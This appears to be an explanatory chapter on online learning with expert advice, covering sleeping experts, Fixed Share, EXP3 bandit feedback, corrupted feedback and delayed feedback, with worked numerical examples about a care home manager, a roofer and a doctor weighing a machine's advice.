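The manager of a care home puts every difficult question to a doctor, a lawyer and a general AI model. Half of her questions are medical and half are legal. Suppose the advisors are right this often:

| Advisor | On medicine | On law | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Lawyer | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| AI model | 75% | 75% | 75% |

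If the manager keeps one weight per advisor, Hedge will settle on the AI model, and she will make about 250 mistakes in 1,000 questions. Her regret will be small, because the AI model is the best single advisor. But somebody who followed the doctor on medicine and the lawyer on law would make only about 100 mistakes. *Expertise Trees Resolve Knowledge Limitations in Collective Decision-Making* (Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2023) shows that any rule that picks the same advisor for every question falls behind somebody who matches advisors to questions, by an amount proportional to the number of rounds. The manager falls behind by about 15 mistakes per 100 questions.

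She could keep a notebook for each field and run Hedge separately in each. With three advisors and 500 questions per field, her regret is at most 17 in each, so she can expect at most about 133 mistakes. This works as long as every question belongs to exactly one field, but a question about medical negligence belongs to both. With ten overlapping fields, she might need a notebook for each of 1,024 combinations, most of them nearly empty.

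### Sleeping experts

Avrim Blum introduced a better solution in 1997, in work on software that schedules meetings, and Freund, Schapire, Yoram Singer and Warmuth developed it further in the same year. They allow an expert to be silent in some rounds. Researchers call such an expert a sleeping expert or a specialist, and say that it is awake in the rounds in which it gives advice. The learner chooses only among the experts who are awake, and she compares herself with each expert only on that expert's awake rounds:

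Regret against i = Σ (learner's loss − loss of i), summed over the rounds in which i is awake

The manager can now enter the doctor twice, as "the doctor on medicine" and "the doctor on law". Each is treated as a separate expert with its own weight, and each is asleep when the question belongs to the other.

For example, suppose she asks only the doctor and the AI model, and treats the AI model as a single expert who is always awake. All weights start at 1. After each question, she multiplies the weight of every awake expert by 1 + 0.5 × (her expected loss − the expert's loss) and leaves the weights of sleeping experts unchanged. In the first four questions, the doctor is right on medicine and wrong on law, and the AI model does the opposite.

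| Question | Doctor on medicine | Doctor on law | AI model | Chance that she follows the doctor | Who is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, medicine | 1 | asleep | 1 | 50% | doctor |
| 2, law | asleep | 1 | 0.75 | 57% | AI model |
| 3, medicine | 1.25 | asleep | 0.96 | 56% | doctor |
| 4, law | asleep | 0.79 | 0.69 | 53% | AI model |
| 5, if medicine | 1.52 | asleep | 0.88 | 63% | |
| 5, if law | asleep | 0.60 | 0.88 | 41% | |

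With one weight per advisor, she would be back at 50 percent, since the doctor and the AI model have each been wrong twice.

### The abstention trick

The guarantee for sleeping experts follows from the ordinary one if the learner treats every sleeping expert as having made the same decision she did. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* calls this the "abstention trick" and credits it to Chernov and Vovk's *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009).

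1. She rescales the weights of the awake experts so that they add up to 1, and draws one of them. Call her expected loss h.
2. When the outcome comes in, she writes down h as the loss of every sleeping expert.
3. The weighted average of all N losses is still h, because adding entries equal to an average doesn't change it. She is therefore playing an ordinary game in which all N experts have a loss in every round.
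4. The ordinary regret bound applies to that game. In the rounds in which expert i slept, her loss and the expert's are equal and cancel. What remains is her regret against i on its awake rounds.

The sleepers can copy her decision without circularity because it depends only on the awake experts, so she can make it first. She doesn't need to know in advance when each expert will be awake.

With Hedge, this gives a regret of at most √((T/2) ln N) against every expert at once. The weakness is that T counts all rounds. With nine experts and 1,000 rounds, the bound is 33, which is little use against an expert who was awake for only 50 of them. To get a bound that depends on Tᵢ, the number of rounds in which expert i is awake, the learner needs a separate learning rate ηᵢ for each expert. Pierre Gaillard, Gilles Stoltz and Tim van Erven published a rule of this kind in 2014. Every expert starts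 with weight 1/N, and the learner follows an awake expert with a probability proportional to ηᵢ times its weight. She then multiplies that expert's weight by 1 + ηᵢrₜ, where rₜ is her expected loss minus the expert's. For a sleeping expert, rₜ is zero and the weight stays the same. The proof is short:

1. The total weight never changes. In each round it changes by the sum of ηᵢ × weight × rₜ over the awake experts, and this is zero because her expected loss is the average of their losses with exactly those proportions.
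2. The total therefore stays at 1, and no single weight can exceed 1. Expert i's weight is 1/N times the product of all its factors, so the logarithms of those factors add up to at most ln N.
3. For any x of at least −1/2, ln(1 + x) is at least x − x². If ηᵢ is at most 1/2, this gives ηᵢ × Regret − ηᵢ² × Σ rₜ² ≤ ln N.
4. Each rₜ² is at most 1, and there are Tᵢ awake rounds, so Regret ≤ ln N/ηᵢ + ηᵢTᵢ.

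With ηᵢ = √(ln N/Tᵢ), the regret against expert i is at most 2√(Tᵢ ln N). If an expert is awake so rarely that this rate would exceed 1/2, the bound still holds because it is larger than Tᵢ, and the regret cannot exceed Tᵢ. Against the expert who was awake 50 times, the bound falls from 33 to 21.

These rates require the learner to know beforehand how often each expert will be awake. Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026), in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning*, describe a rule that adjusts its own rates, but its regret bound has a larger constant. With nine experts and 1,000 rounds, the bound limits regret only against experts awake for more than about 95 rounds.

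When the advisors give probabilities and the loss is mixable, the guarantee is much stronger. Chernov and Vovk's learner is never more than (ln N)/η behind any of the N specialists on the rounds when that specialist gives advice, however many such rounds there are. With log loss and nine specialists, the limit is 2.2 points.

### Fields that overlap

A question about medical negligence wakes both the medical and the legal experts. Blum and Lykouris (2019), in *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*, apply this idea to fairness in decisions such as who gets a loan. Each applicant may belong to several groups at once, by sex, age or ethnicity, and the lender wants its predictions for every group to be nearly as accurate as those of the best available rule for that group. They enter each rule once for the whole population and once for each group, and a group's copy is awake only when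 a member of that group applies. The regret in each group is of the order of √(T_g ln N), where T_g is the number of applicants from the group and N is the total number of copies.

The same construction would help the manager if she had ten overlapping fields. She would need 33 experts, three general ones and 30 specialists. The logarithm in the bound would rise from 1.1 to 3.5, making the bound 78 percent larger than with three experts, but it would hold for all ten fields at once.

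This works only if a mistake counts the same in every group it touches. Blum and Lykouris prove that the guarantee can be impossible when each group's error is instead the average of its false-positive rate (the share of bad borrowers who get a loan) and its false-negative rate (the share of good borrowers who don't). Suppose 100 applicants belong to both group A and group B. Half would repay, but the lender can't tell which. Group A has 950 other members, who would all default, and group B has 950 others, who would all repay. The lender can identify all of these. If she lends to the 100, group A's average error rate is 2.5 percent and group B's is 50 percent, because B's only bad borrowers are among the 100 and all of them got loans. If she refuses them, the figures swap. Any compromise leaves at least one group above 26 percent, even though she makes about 50 mistakes whatever she does.

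Overlap also makes it harder to benefit from a steady margin between the best expert and the others. Sun and colleagues assume that cases come from one fixed distribution, and show that a margin over the field as a whole is not enough for fast learning. The best expert on medicine must lead by a margin in every combination of fields that includes medicine, for instance on purely medical questions and also on those that are both medical and legal. The gap between the learner's error rate and that expert's then shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of cases. Their rule achieves this without advance information about whether the condition holds, and keeps the slower rate in fields where it fails.

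### Who decides when an expert is awake?

Advisors can decide for themselves when to be awake, and decline to answer otherwise. Under Chernov and Vovk's rule, an awake expert's weight rises only if the expert does better than the learner on the same question. A doctor who answers only easy questions that everybody gets right will have an excellent record but gain no weight. Some versions of the rule also let an expert be partly awake, by stating a confidence between 0 and 1.

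The learner can also use fixed categories, such as calendar periods. Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues (2012), in *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts*, forecast the next day's electricity consumption hourly for Slovakia and half-hourly for France. Their experts specialise in periods such as holidays, summer or winter, so the forecaster knows the day before which ones to use.

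Often nobody knows beforehand when each advisor will do well. Pfitzner, Wintenberger and Mestre (2026), in *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part II*, combined temperature forecasts for 33 French weather stations, up to 84 hours ahead, on 1,253 days between March 2020 and September 2023. Seven of their eleven experts were ordinary forecasts, and the other four were deliberately too cold or too warm. The biased ones are bad on average but valuable in a cold spell or heat wave that the others miss. An ordinary combination rule soon gives them almost no weight, and it can't restore that weight in the few days a cold spell lasts.

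Pfitzner and colleagues therefore let the biased experts sleep and trained a second model to wake them. Each day, this model predicts the error of the ordinary combination from inputs such as how much the forecasts disagree. If it predicts that the combination will be at least half a degree too warm, it wakes the two cold experts. If it predicts that the combination will be at least half a degree too cold, it wakes the two warm ones.

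| | Typical error (root mean square) | Error exceeded in 5% of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary combination | 1.24 °C | 2.53 °C |
| With sleeping experts | 1.21 °C | 2.46 °C |
| Best fixed mixture in hindsight | 1.23 °C | 2.50 °C |

The average gain is small, and the improvement in typical error was statistically significant for only 36 percent of station and forecast horizon combinations. The gain was larger where forecasting is difficult. When the temperature was within one degree of freezing in November and December, the typical error fell from 1.45 to 1.29 °C. In Chamonix in December 2021, every expert except the two cold ones was far too warm for weeks. The ordinary combination hardly adjusted, while the second model woke the cold experts whenever they were needed. If it always woke the right experts, the typical error at all stations would fall to 1.08 °C, so most of the possible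 gain from better waking has not yet been achieved.

Abels and colleagues let the learner discover the fields herself. Their expertise tree starts with one set of weights for all questions. For each feature of a question, such as the patient's age, it tries several cut-off points and estimates how much better it would have done with separate weights on each side. If the best cut-off gives an improvement, the tree splits there and looks for further splits on each side.

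Splitting can increase regret because each side learns from fewer questions. A needless split multiplies regret by up to √2, with the largest increase when the two sides are equal in size. An even split is worthwhile only if it improves the average result by more than about 0.41 × regret/T. With Hedge's bound for three advisors, that is 10 percentage points over 10 questions, 3 points over 100 and 1 point over 1,000. The care home manager would gain 15 points by separating medicine from law, so she should do that almost at once. She should wait much longer before separating cardiology from dermatology.

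Abels and colleagues ran simulations with 1,000 rounds and either 4 or 32 advisors. A leading rule that did not distinguish between fields failed to learn when there was more than one field. The expertise tree did learn, and it lost almost nothing when there was only one field. But it fell further behind a rule that knew the true fields as the number of fields grew to 64, and as the number of irrelevant features grew. The simulated advisors were honest in some fields and deliberately misleading in others, so the borders between fields were much sharper than those between real professions.

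### Just outside the field

Sorting questions by field can fail near the boundaries between fields. Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, argues that experts are especially dangerous on questions that resemble their own field but have different causes. The familiar vocabulary triggers habits that work in their own field, and they feel as sure as usual. Mars predicts that they will then do worse than people with no training in either field. Mars bases this hypothesis on earlier psychological research and presents no new data.

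The prediction matters here because an advisor's overall record in a field can hide errors at the field's border. Suppose 20 of the manager's 500 medical questions are really about law, for instance whether a confused patient may refuse treatment. If the doctor is right on 442 of the other 480 and on 8 of these 20, the record still shows 90 percent. The manager could make "medical law" a third field. With three advisors in three fields, however, the guarantee only limits her regret on those 20 questions to 13, which hardly protects her. Border questions are usually rare, so a track record gives the least information about them. Mars suggests consulting several specialists at once and treating disagreement as a warning, which requires no track record. This method fails if no advisor understands the question and they all make the same mistake.

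### When an advisor's quality changes

Fields don't help if a forecaster gets worse or better over time. Hedge counts old losses as much as recent ones, so a long bad record takes equally long to repair. Suppose the roofer uses Hedge with a learning rate of 0.1 on two forecasters. For 400 days, A loses 0.6 points a day and B loses 0.1, and then they swap. A is then 200 points behind and needs another 400 days to catch up. Over those 400 days, the roofer loses about 193 points more than if she had switched to A immediately.

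Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth published a remedy in 1998, called Fixed Share. The learner updates the weights exactly as in Hedge. She then takes a small fraction α of every expert's weight and divides it equally among all N of them, so an expert with a share p of the weight ends up with

(1 − α)p + α/N

With α = 1 percent, A still has 9 percent of the weight after 400 bad days, because the small amounts of weight it receives add up. A then takes 36 days to catch up with B, and the roofer loses 13 points to the delay instead of 193. While B is the better forecaster, she loses a little under 0.05 points a day by keeping some weight on A.

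Fixed Share competes with the best sequence of experts, for example "B until day 400, then A". *Efficient tracking* explains that it can do this because it gives the same forecasts as Hedge would if Hedge treated every possible sequence as a separate expert. The starting weight of a sequence is the probability of producing it by picking a random expert on the first day and then, each day after that, drawing a new one with probability α. With five forecasters and 1,000 days there are 5^1000 sequences, but the learner only has to keep five weights.

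With log loss, the usual bound for unequal starting weights then limits the regret against a sequence with k switches to

ln N + k ln(N/α) + (T − 1 − k) ln(1/(1 − α))

With five forecasters, 1,000 days, three switches and α = 0.3 percent, the bound is 27, compared with 1.6 if she only wants to match the best single forecaster. Each switch adds about 8.4 points to the bound. If she doesn't know how many switches to expect, she can set α to 1/t on day t, and the bound becomes 34. Switches raise the bound more if she has to act on one forecaster a day and counts her mistakes. The bound is then 116 mistakes for three switches, compared with 28 for none. Fixed Share is worth using only if the best sequence of forecasters is far better than the best single forecaster.

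How long the changes last also matters. Pfitzner and colleagues tried Fixed Share on their temperature data and found that it added noise. They think it suits lasting changes better, whereas their biased experts become useful for a few days at a time.

### Newcomers

New advisors can also join the pool later. If the roofer gave a new forecaster a clean record under Hedge, it would immediately outweigh everyone who had been making mistakes for years. Giving it the worst record in the pool would mean ignoring it for a long time. With the abstention trick, the roofer can instead treat the newcomer as an expert who has been asleep until now. The newcomer starts with the roofer's own total loss, and the roofer's regret against it counts only from the day it arrives. A new version of an AI model can join the same way.

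With log loss and equal starting weights, a sixth forecaster who joins on day 501 gets one sixth of the weight, and from then on the roofer is never more than ln 6, or 1.8 points, behind it. But if 1,000 apps joined her five forecasters on the same day, they would take 99.5 percent of the weight. To prevent this, she can give each app a starting weight of 1/1,000, so that together they count as one forecaster. Her bound is then still 1.8 points against each of the old forecasters, and 8.7 against the best app.

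## What if feedback is partial or wrong?

The roofer gets full feedback on weather forecasts but only bandit feedback on leak repairs. Ten advisors may each recommend a different repair, but she can carry out only one, and she finds out only whether that one worked. Software that sends each question to only one of several AI models also gets bandit feedback, as do voters, who see only how the party in office governed.

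### Following advisors she doubts

Suppose the roofer has two advisors. A's repairs work 60 percent of the time and B's 80 percent. She tries each once, then always follows the one with the higher observed success rate. There is a 12 percent chance that A's first repair works and B's fails. B's observed rate is then zero, and A's can never fall that low, so she never tries B again. From then on, her expected regret grows by 0.2 with every leak. With full feedback, she would see B's later successes and eventually switch. When she sees only the results of the advice she follows, she can correct the mistake only by sometimes following the advisor who looks worse.

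Raw failure counts can also mislead her. Suppose advisor C's repairs fail 10 percent of the time and she follows him on 900 leaks, while D's fail 50 percent of the time and she follows him on 100. She then records about 90 failures for C and 50 for D, even though C is the better advisor. Comparing failure rates would solve this if all leaks were equally hard to repair, but she may have followed D mostly in winter, when most repairs fail.

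EXP3, which Peter Auer and colleagues published in 2002, solves both problems. Its name stands for exploration, exploitation and exponentiation. It is Hedge with estimated losses:

1. The learner follows one expert, drawn at random with the current weights as probabilities.
2. She divides the loss she sees by the probability with which she chose that expert, and records the result as the expert's loss. She records a loss of 0 for everybody else.
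3. She updates all the weights with these numbers, exactly as in Hedge.

If she follows an expert with probability 0.1 and loses 1 point, she records a loss of 10. She follows him only one time in ten, so on average she records 1, the true loss. The same holds for any probability above zero. In the example, C's 90 failures become about 100 and D's 50 become about 500, which is what each would have lost if she had followed him on all 1,000 leaks.

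Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, first has the learner pick at random in a small share of rounds so that she tries everyone. He then shows that this step is unnecessary, because Hedge never lets a weight fall to zero.

### The price of seeing one loss

The proof of Hedge's regret bound relied on losses between 0 and 1, but the estimates can be far larger. For any x of at least 0, however, e^(−x) is at most 1 − x + x²/2. With this inequality in place of Hoeffding's lemma, the same argument gives

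Regret ≤ ln N / η + (η/2) × Σₜ Σᵢ pₜ(i) × (estimated loss of i)²

Expert i adds to the last sum only if the learner follows it, which happens with probability p, and it then adds p × (loss/p)². On average this is the squared loss, which is at most 1. The N experts therefore add at most N per round, and the bound on expected regret becomes ln N/η + ηTN/2. The best learning rate is √(2 ln N/(TN)), which gives

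Regret ≤ √(2TN ln N)

With ten experts and 1,000 rounds, this is about 215, compared with 34 under full feedback. Slivkins's proof has a larger constant and gives 527. The number of experts now matters much more because it appears outside the logarithm.

| Rounds needed for an average regret of at most 5% | Full feedback | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 10 experts | 461 | 18,421 |
| 1,000 experts | 1,382 | 5.5 million |

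A roofer with one leak a day would need 50 years instead of 15 months. A better rule won't help much, because according to Slivkins every rule has worst-case regret of at least order √(TN). A method from 2010 achieves that order.

The bound also holds only on average over her random draws. If she follows an expert she had given a probability of 0.1 percent and the advice fails, she records a loss of 1,000. At the best learning rate, 0.021, that loss almost eliminates the expert for the rest of the game, however good the expert is. Auer and colleagues also published a variant whose guarantee holds with high probability.

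She can learn faster if her advisors often agree. If six of the ten recommend the same repair, trying it once tests all six advisors. Exp4, the version of EXP3 for this case, divides the loss by the total probability of choosing that repair and records the result as the loss of every advisor who recommended it. By the argument above, the regret is at most √(2TK ln N), where K is the number of different repairs. With two possible repairs, this bound is 96 for ten advisors and only 166 for a thousand.

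### When only acting reveals the truth

Some decisions give no feedback unless the learner acts. Researchers call this case "apple tasting", because a person finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) gives the example of a spam filter. If the filter lets spam through, the user can report the mistake, but few users check the spam folder for real messages.

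Acting reveals the truth, and with it the loss of every expert. Not acting hides even the learner's own loss. Suppose she has to judge 1,000 apples, and one of her experts is always right. Chase and Mehalel describe two situations that are easy to handle:

- If half of the remaining experts recommend each apple, she should taste every one. Each bad apple eliminates half of the experts, so with ten experts she tastes at most three bad apples.
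- If only one expert recommends each apple, she should throw apples away until she has ignored the same expert about 32 times (the square root of 1,000), and follow that expert from then on, until it recommends a bad apple. She throws away at most 32 good apples, because only the perfect expert recommends those. She also tastes at most about 32 bad ones, since each takes 32 ignored recommendations.

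Their algorithm uses exponential weights to handle everything in between. If the best expert makes k mistakes, the learner makes on the order of √(T(k + ln N)), and no deterministic rule can do better when there are many experts. Randomised rules can achieve k plus a term of order √(T ln N). If the best expert errs 100 times in 10,000 rounds, a deterministic rule makes on the order of 1,000 mistakes, while a randomised one can make a few hundred.

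### A doctor who never finds out

A doctor who orders a biopsy learns whether the patient has cancer, but she may never find out if she decides against it. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) presents a mathematical model of such a doctor, who gets advice from a machine without knowing whether it is better or worse than she is. She always makes the choice that looks best for the current patient, and she updates her belief about the machine only when a biopsy shows who was right.

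This example fits their model. One patient in five has cancer, and the doctor wants a biopsy if the chance of cancer is at least 25 percent. She judges 80 percent of patients correctly, whether or not they have cancer. The machine judges either 90 or 70 percent correctly, and its errors are independent of hers. The true figure is 90 percent, but her behaviour depends on how strongly she believes this. The table shows what typically happens over 100 patients.

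| Her belief that the machine is better | She orders a biopsy if | Biopsies | Cancers found (of 20) | Odds she gives the better machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | she suspects cancer | 32 | 16 | rise 41-fold |
| 25% to 71% | she and the machine both do | 16 | 14 | rise 6-fold |
| Above 71% | the machine does | 26 | 18 | fall 71-fold |

The more she relies on the machine, the worse it looks to her. Once she follows it completely, she checks only the 26 patients it flags, of whom 18 have cancer and 8 don't. The better machine flags patients with cancer 1.3 times as often as the worse one, and healthy patients a third as often. Each confirmed alarm therefore multiplies her odds that she has the better machine by 1.3, and each false alarm divides them by 3. The machine was also right about 72 healthy patients, but she never checks them, so they don't raise the odds.

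Once her belief falls below 71 percent, she starts overruling the machine again. Its record then improves, and her belief recovers. In this example, the cycle repeats forever if fewer than 33 percent of patients have cancer. In the middle range, she finds four fewer cancers per 100 patients than she would by following the machine.

If the machine is worse and the disease is common, she may end up believing the machine is better. Suppose 70 percent of patients are ill and she treats anyone whose chance of being ill is at least 70 percent. Once she trusts the worse machine, it flags 58 patients in 100, and 49 of them are ill. Its record looks excellent to her, and she doesn't check the 21 ill patients it missed. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that in such cases she eventually becomes convinced either that the machine is worse or that it is better, each with a probability above zero.

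Both failures can happen without prejudice against machines. In an article by ESMT Berlin, where both of them work, de Véricourt says that people who overrule algorithms may have learned from too few of the cases. Prejudice can make things worse, though. In the first example, if the doctor gives each of the machine's errors a little more than twice the weight it deserves, she ends up certain that the machine is worse when it is actually better.

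She could follow EXP3 and sometimes act on advice she doubts, but this would mean ordering biopsies that she thinks are unnecessary. De Véricourt and Gurkan show that she can also learn from the unchecked cases. In the first example, she and the machine both see no cancer in 58 patients out of 100 if the machine is the better one, and in 46 if it is the worse one. Each such patient is weak evidence for the better machine, and multiplies the odds that she has it by 1.26. If she counts these patients, the odds rise about 9,700-fold over 100 patients instead of falling 71-fold. This requires her to know how common the disease is and how accurate each kind of machine would be, both of which are given in the model. If she doesn't know these, she could follow up a random tenth of the unflagged patients with a harmless test and count each result ten times, as EXP3 would.

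### Wrong feedback

Feedback can also be false, but random errors do little harm. Suppose one of ten forecasters is always right, but the roofer's notebook has the wrong weather on 10 percent of days, at random. If she uses the randomised weighted majority algorithm with a penalty factor of 1/3, her expected number of mistakes is at most 5.8, however many years she works. If the notebook is wrong on 40 percent of days, the right penalty factor is 0.82 and the bound is 114. Both bounds come from a formula that Shai Ben-David, Dávid Pál and Shai Shalev-Shwartz published in 2009, ln N/(1 − 2√(γ(1 − γ))), where N is the number of forecasters and γ is the share of wrong entries.

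Someone who wants to mislead her can do far more damage. In *Online Learning with Nasty Experts*, Papagiannis, Szpankowski and Wu let an adversary choose both the true losses, which the learner never sees, and the reported ones. One expert must have a true loss of zero, and each expert's reported losses may differ from its true losses by at most C points in total. This is like letting repair firms each post up to C fake reviews or have up to C genuine ones removed.

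If the learner knows C, she can drop every expert whose reported losses total more than C and follow one of the rest, chosen uniformly at random. The perfect expert always stays, because all its reported losses are false and can't add up to more than C. Her total loss is at most (2C + 1) ln N + 2C, or 134 points for ten experts and C = 20, however long the game lasts.

The product of C and ln N is unavoidable. Suppose there are eight firms and C is 20, so no firm can have more than 20 fake reviews. For 20 rounds, four of the firms do bad work, but fake reviews make all eight look perfect. Then the truth about those four comes out, and for the next 20 rounds two of the remaining four do bad work behind fake reviews. Once those two are exposed, one of the last two does the same for 20 rounds. In each of the 60 rounds, half of the firms that still look perfect are bad, so the learner's expected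 loss is at least 30 points whatever she does.

Hedge can do much worse than the elimination rule. An adversary can first use false reports to give the perfect expert a loss of C, which leaves it with hardly any weight. The adversary then picks a different expert in each phase. For a few rounds every expert except the perfect one does badly, but the reports hide the chosen expert's losses, so Hedge gives it at least half the weight. For the rest of the phase the chosen expert is always wrong, while the reports show no losses for any expert. With 1,000 experts, C = 1,000 and a learning rate of 1, the learner loses more than 70,000 points, whereas the elimination rule's bound is about 15,800. Hedge does badly because it concentrates its weight on the expert with the best reported record, and here that record is always faked. The elimination rule would have given that expert at most a small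 share until few experts were left.

In general, Hedge with a fixed learning rate can lose on the order of ηC²/ln N. Sima, Papagiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Online Learning with Adversarially Corrupted Experts*, show that a learning rate of 1/C reduces this to the order of C ln N. A learner who doesn't know C can estimate it from the smallest total reported loss of any expert, which is never more than C. Whenever this total reaches twice her current estimate, she updates the estimate, resets all the weights and lowers the learning rate. Her loss is then at most on the order of C ln C ln N.

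The restarts are essential because without them, the steep penalties from early rounds stay in the weights, and an adversary can use them to keep much of the weight on experts who are secretly wrong. Sima and colleagues prove that if the learner adjusts the learning rate but never restarts, her loss can grow almost as fast as C^1.5. In their simulations with up to 4,096 experts, it grew like C^1.44 without restarts and like C^1.03 with them.

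They also drop the assumption of a perfect expert. If the best expert loses L points and C is at least 1, well-tuned Hedge has regret of order √(C(C + L) ln N) + C ln N. This bound is useful only if C is small compared with the number of rounds, T. If an adversary falsifies a fixed share of all reports and chooses which ones, both C and the bound grow in proportion to T.

### Advice that changes later outcomes

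A man with back pain can either exercise or take painkillers each day. A day on painkillers gives him 0.5 points of discomfort. A day of exercise gives him 0.8 if he has exercised for fewer than seven days in a row, and 0.2 after that. Over 1,000 days, taking painkillers every day gives him 500 points of discomfort, and exercising every day gives him about 204.

If he tries exercise for a day or two at a time, his loss is always 0.8, so he will settle on painkillers. His regret will then be close to zero, because exercise would have given him a loss of 0.8 on each of those days. Regret compares him with somebody who exercises every day despite having taken painkillers the day before, which nobody could do for 1,000 days. Full feedback wouldn't help, since it would show a loss of 0.8 for exercise each day.

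*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) therefore proposes policy regret, which is the learner's total loss minus what he would have lost by following one expert from the first round, including how that would have changed later losses. The man's policy regret is 296. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) points out that ordinary regret has this flaw whenever losses depend on even one earlier decision.

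Arora and colleagues also show that a bad learner can have low ordinary regret. Suppose that following a certain expert makes every expert's advice fail in the next round. A learner who always follows that expert loses a point in nearly every round, but his regret stays tiny because his choices make the experts he is compared with lose just as often.

Their remedy is to follow each choice for a whole batch of rounds and give EXP3 the batch's average loss as if it came from a single round. With 30-day batches, exercise has an average daily loss of 0.34 and does better than painkillers. With 14-day batches the two would tie, and with shorter ones exercise would do worse. If the man knows that past decisions affect him for seven days, he can leave the first seven days of each batch out of the average, which for exercise is then its lasting loss of 0.2.

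Long batches leave few comparisons. In 1,000 days there are only 33 batches of 30 days, and EXP3's regret bound is then about 287 points, nearly as much as he could gain by choosing exercise. In general, if losses depend on the last m decisions, Arora and colleagues bound the policy regret of batched EXP3 by about (m + 1)(7N ln N)^(1/3) T^(2/3). With ten experts and m = 1, this is more than 1,000 points for 1,000 rounds, so it guarantees nothing. Over a million rounds, the bound averages about 0.11 points per round.

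No batch is long enough if a decision can affect losses for ever. Arora and colleagues prove this with an adversary who looks only at the learner's first choice. If the learner first followed one particular expert, he loses 1 point in every later round whatever he does. Otherwise he loses nothing in those rounds. With N experts, the adversary can pick one whom the learner follows first with a probability of at least 1/N. With ten experts and 1,000 rounds, the learner's expected policy regret is therefore about 100 or more, and it grows in proportion to the length of the game, while his ordinary regret is zero.

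## What if feedback comes late?

In the games so far, any feedback reached the learner before her next decision. Suppose the roofer now books jobs 24 days ahead and asks ten forecasters what the weather will be on the day of the job. By the evening when she learns who was right about one booking, she has made 24 more. The delay, d, is the number of rounds between a decision and its feedback, here 24.

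### A separate copy for each day of waiting

Weinberger and Ordentlich (2002), in *On delayed prediction of individual sequences*, reduced this problem to the ordinary one. With Hedge, their method works like this:

1. The roofer keeps d + 1 = 25 notebooks, each with its own Hedge weights, and uses them in turn. The first notebook handles days 1, 26, 51 and so on.
2. When a notebook's turn comes round again, the outcome of its last booking arrived the evening before. Each notebook therefore plays a game without delay that lasts T/(d + 1) rounds, or 40 if T is 1,000.
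3. In each of these games, Hedge's regret is at most √(T ln N / (2(d + 1))), or 6.8 for ten forecasters.
4. The best forecaster over all 1,000 days can't have a smaller total loss than the 25 separate winners of the 25 games combined. The roofer's regret is therefore at most the sum of the regrets in the notebooks.

Multiplying the bound in step 3 by d + 1 gives

Regret ≤ √((d + 1)(T/2) ln N)

| Delay | Notebooks | Rounds per notebook | Regret bound over 1,000 rounds |
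|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 34 |
| 24 | 25 | 40 | 170 |
| 99 | 100 | 10 | 339 |
| 999 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,073 |

In the last row, no outcome arrives before the last decision. The bound is larger than the 1,000 points she could lose, so it guarantees nothing. A delay of d rounds also multiplies the number of rounds she needs by d + 1. To get within five percentage points of the best of ten forecasters, she needs 461 days without delay and 11,513 days, or more than 31 years, with a delay of 24 days.

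No rule can do much better in the worst case. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) describes an adversary who changes the losses only once every d + 1 rounds. The roofer then gets no feedback on a 25-day spell until it is over, so she in effect plays 40 rounds with 25 points at stake in each. If a separate coin toss decides whether each forecaster is right or wrong for a whole spell, the luckiest of ten will typically finish about 120 points ahead of her.

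Delay does much less harm when conditions are stable, because it then adds to the regret instead of multiplying it, as Joulani and colleagues explain. Suppose the best of ten forecasters is wrong on 10 percent of days and the others on 30 percent. If the roofer uses one set of Hedge weights and updates it whenever an outcome arrives, her weights are always 24 days behind those of a roofer without delay. She therefore spends 24 extra days with equal weights, making on average 0.18 more mistakes a day than the best forecaster, or 4.3 in total. Keeping 25 notebooks is wasteful here, because she has to find the best forecaster separately in each one, from only 40 outcomes.

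### One set of weights

Korotin, V'yugin and Burnaev (2019), in *Adaptive Hedging under Delayed Feedback*, criticise separate copies because each uses only part of the record and learns nothing from the others. They prove a bound for a single Hedge learner that uses whatever losses have arrived so far. The proof compares the roofer with an imaginary twin who has the same learning rate η but gets every outcome without delay.

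1. The twin's regret is at most ln N/η + ηT/8, as in the ordinary proof.
2. On a given day, the roofer is still waiting for m outcomes that the twin already has. They would multiply each of the roofer's weights by a factor between e^(−ηm) and 1.
3. For any group of forecasters, the odds that she follows a member of the group therefore differ from the twin's by a factor of at most e^(ηm). The log-odds differ by at most ηm. Since a probability never changes by more than a quarter of the change in its log-odds, the probabilities differ by at most ηm/4.
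4. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so the two expected losses that day also differ by at most ηm/4.
5. An outcome that takes five rounds to arrive is missing in five rounds. Over the whole game, the values of m therefore add up to the total delay D, which is the sum of all the separate delays.

Together these steps give

Regret ≤ ln N/η + ηT/8 + ηD/4

and the best learning rate turns this into √((T/2 + D) ln N).

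In the roofer's case D is 23,700, if we count only the rounds in which she could have used the missing outcomes. Her bound is 236, against 170 with the notebooks, but she benefits from the whole record when the weather is good. The best learning rate is 0.0195, about a seventh of the best rate without delay, 0.136. If she kept the rate at 0.136, the bound would be 838, because she would keep reacting to mistakes she had already corrected before she could see the effect of the correction, like somebody adjusting a shower with a long pipe.

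The bound doesn't require equal delays. *Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) credits Quanrud and Khashabi's *Online Learning with Adversarial Delays* with the first such guarantee for arbitrary delays, of order √((T + D) ln N), where D is the total delay. When that delay is spread evenly over the rounds, no rule can achieve a lower order, as the adversary with the 25-day spells shows.

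Suppose 900 of 1,000 outcomes arrive immediately and the other 100 each take 100 rounds. D is then at most 10,000 and the bound is about 155, regardless of which outcomes are slow. With separate copies, the bound depends on the timing. Joulani and colleagues extend that method to varying delays by starting a new copy whenever all the existing ones are waiting. If every tenth outcome is slow, the learner needs 11 copies and the bound is 113, but if the 100 slow outcomes are consecutive, she needs 101 copies and the bound is 341.

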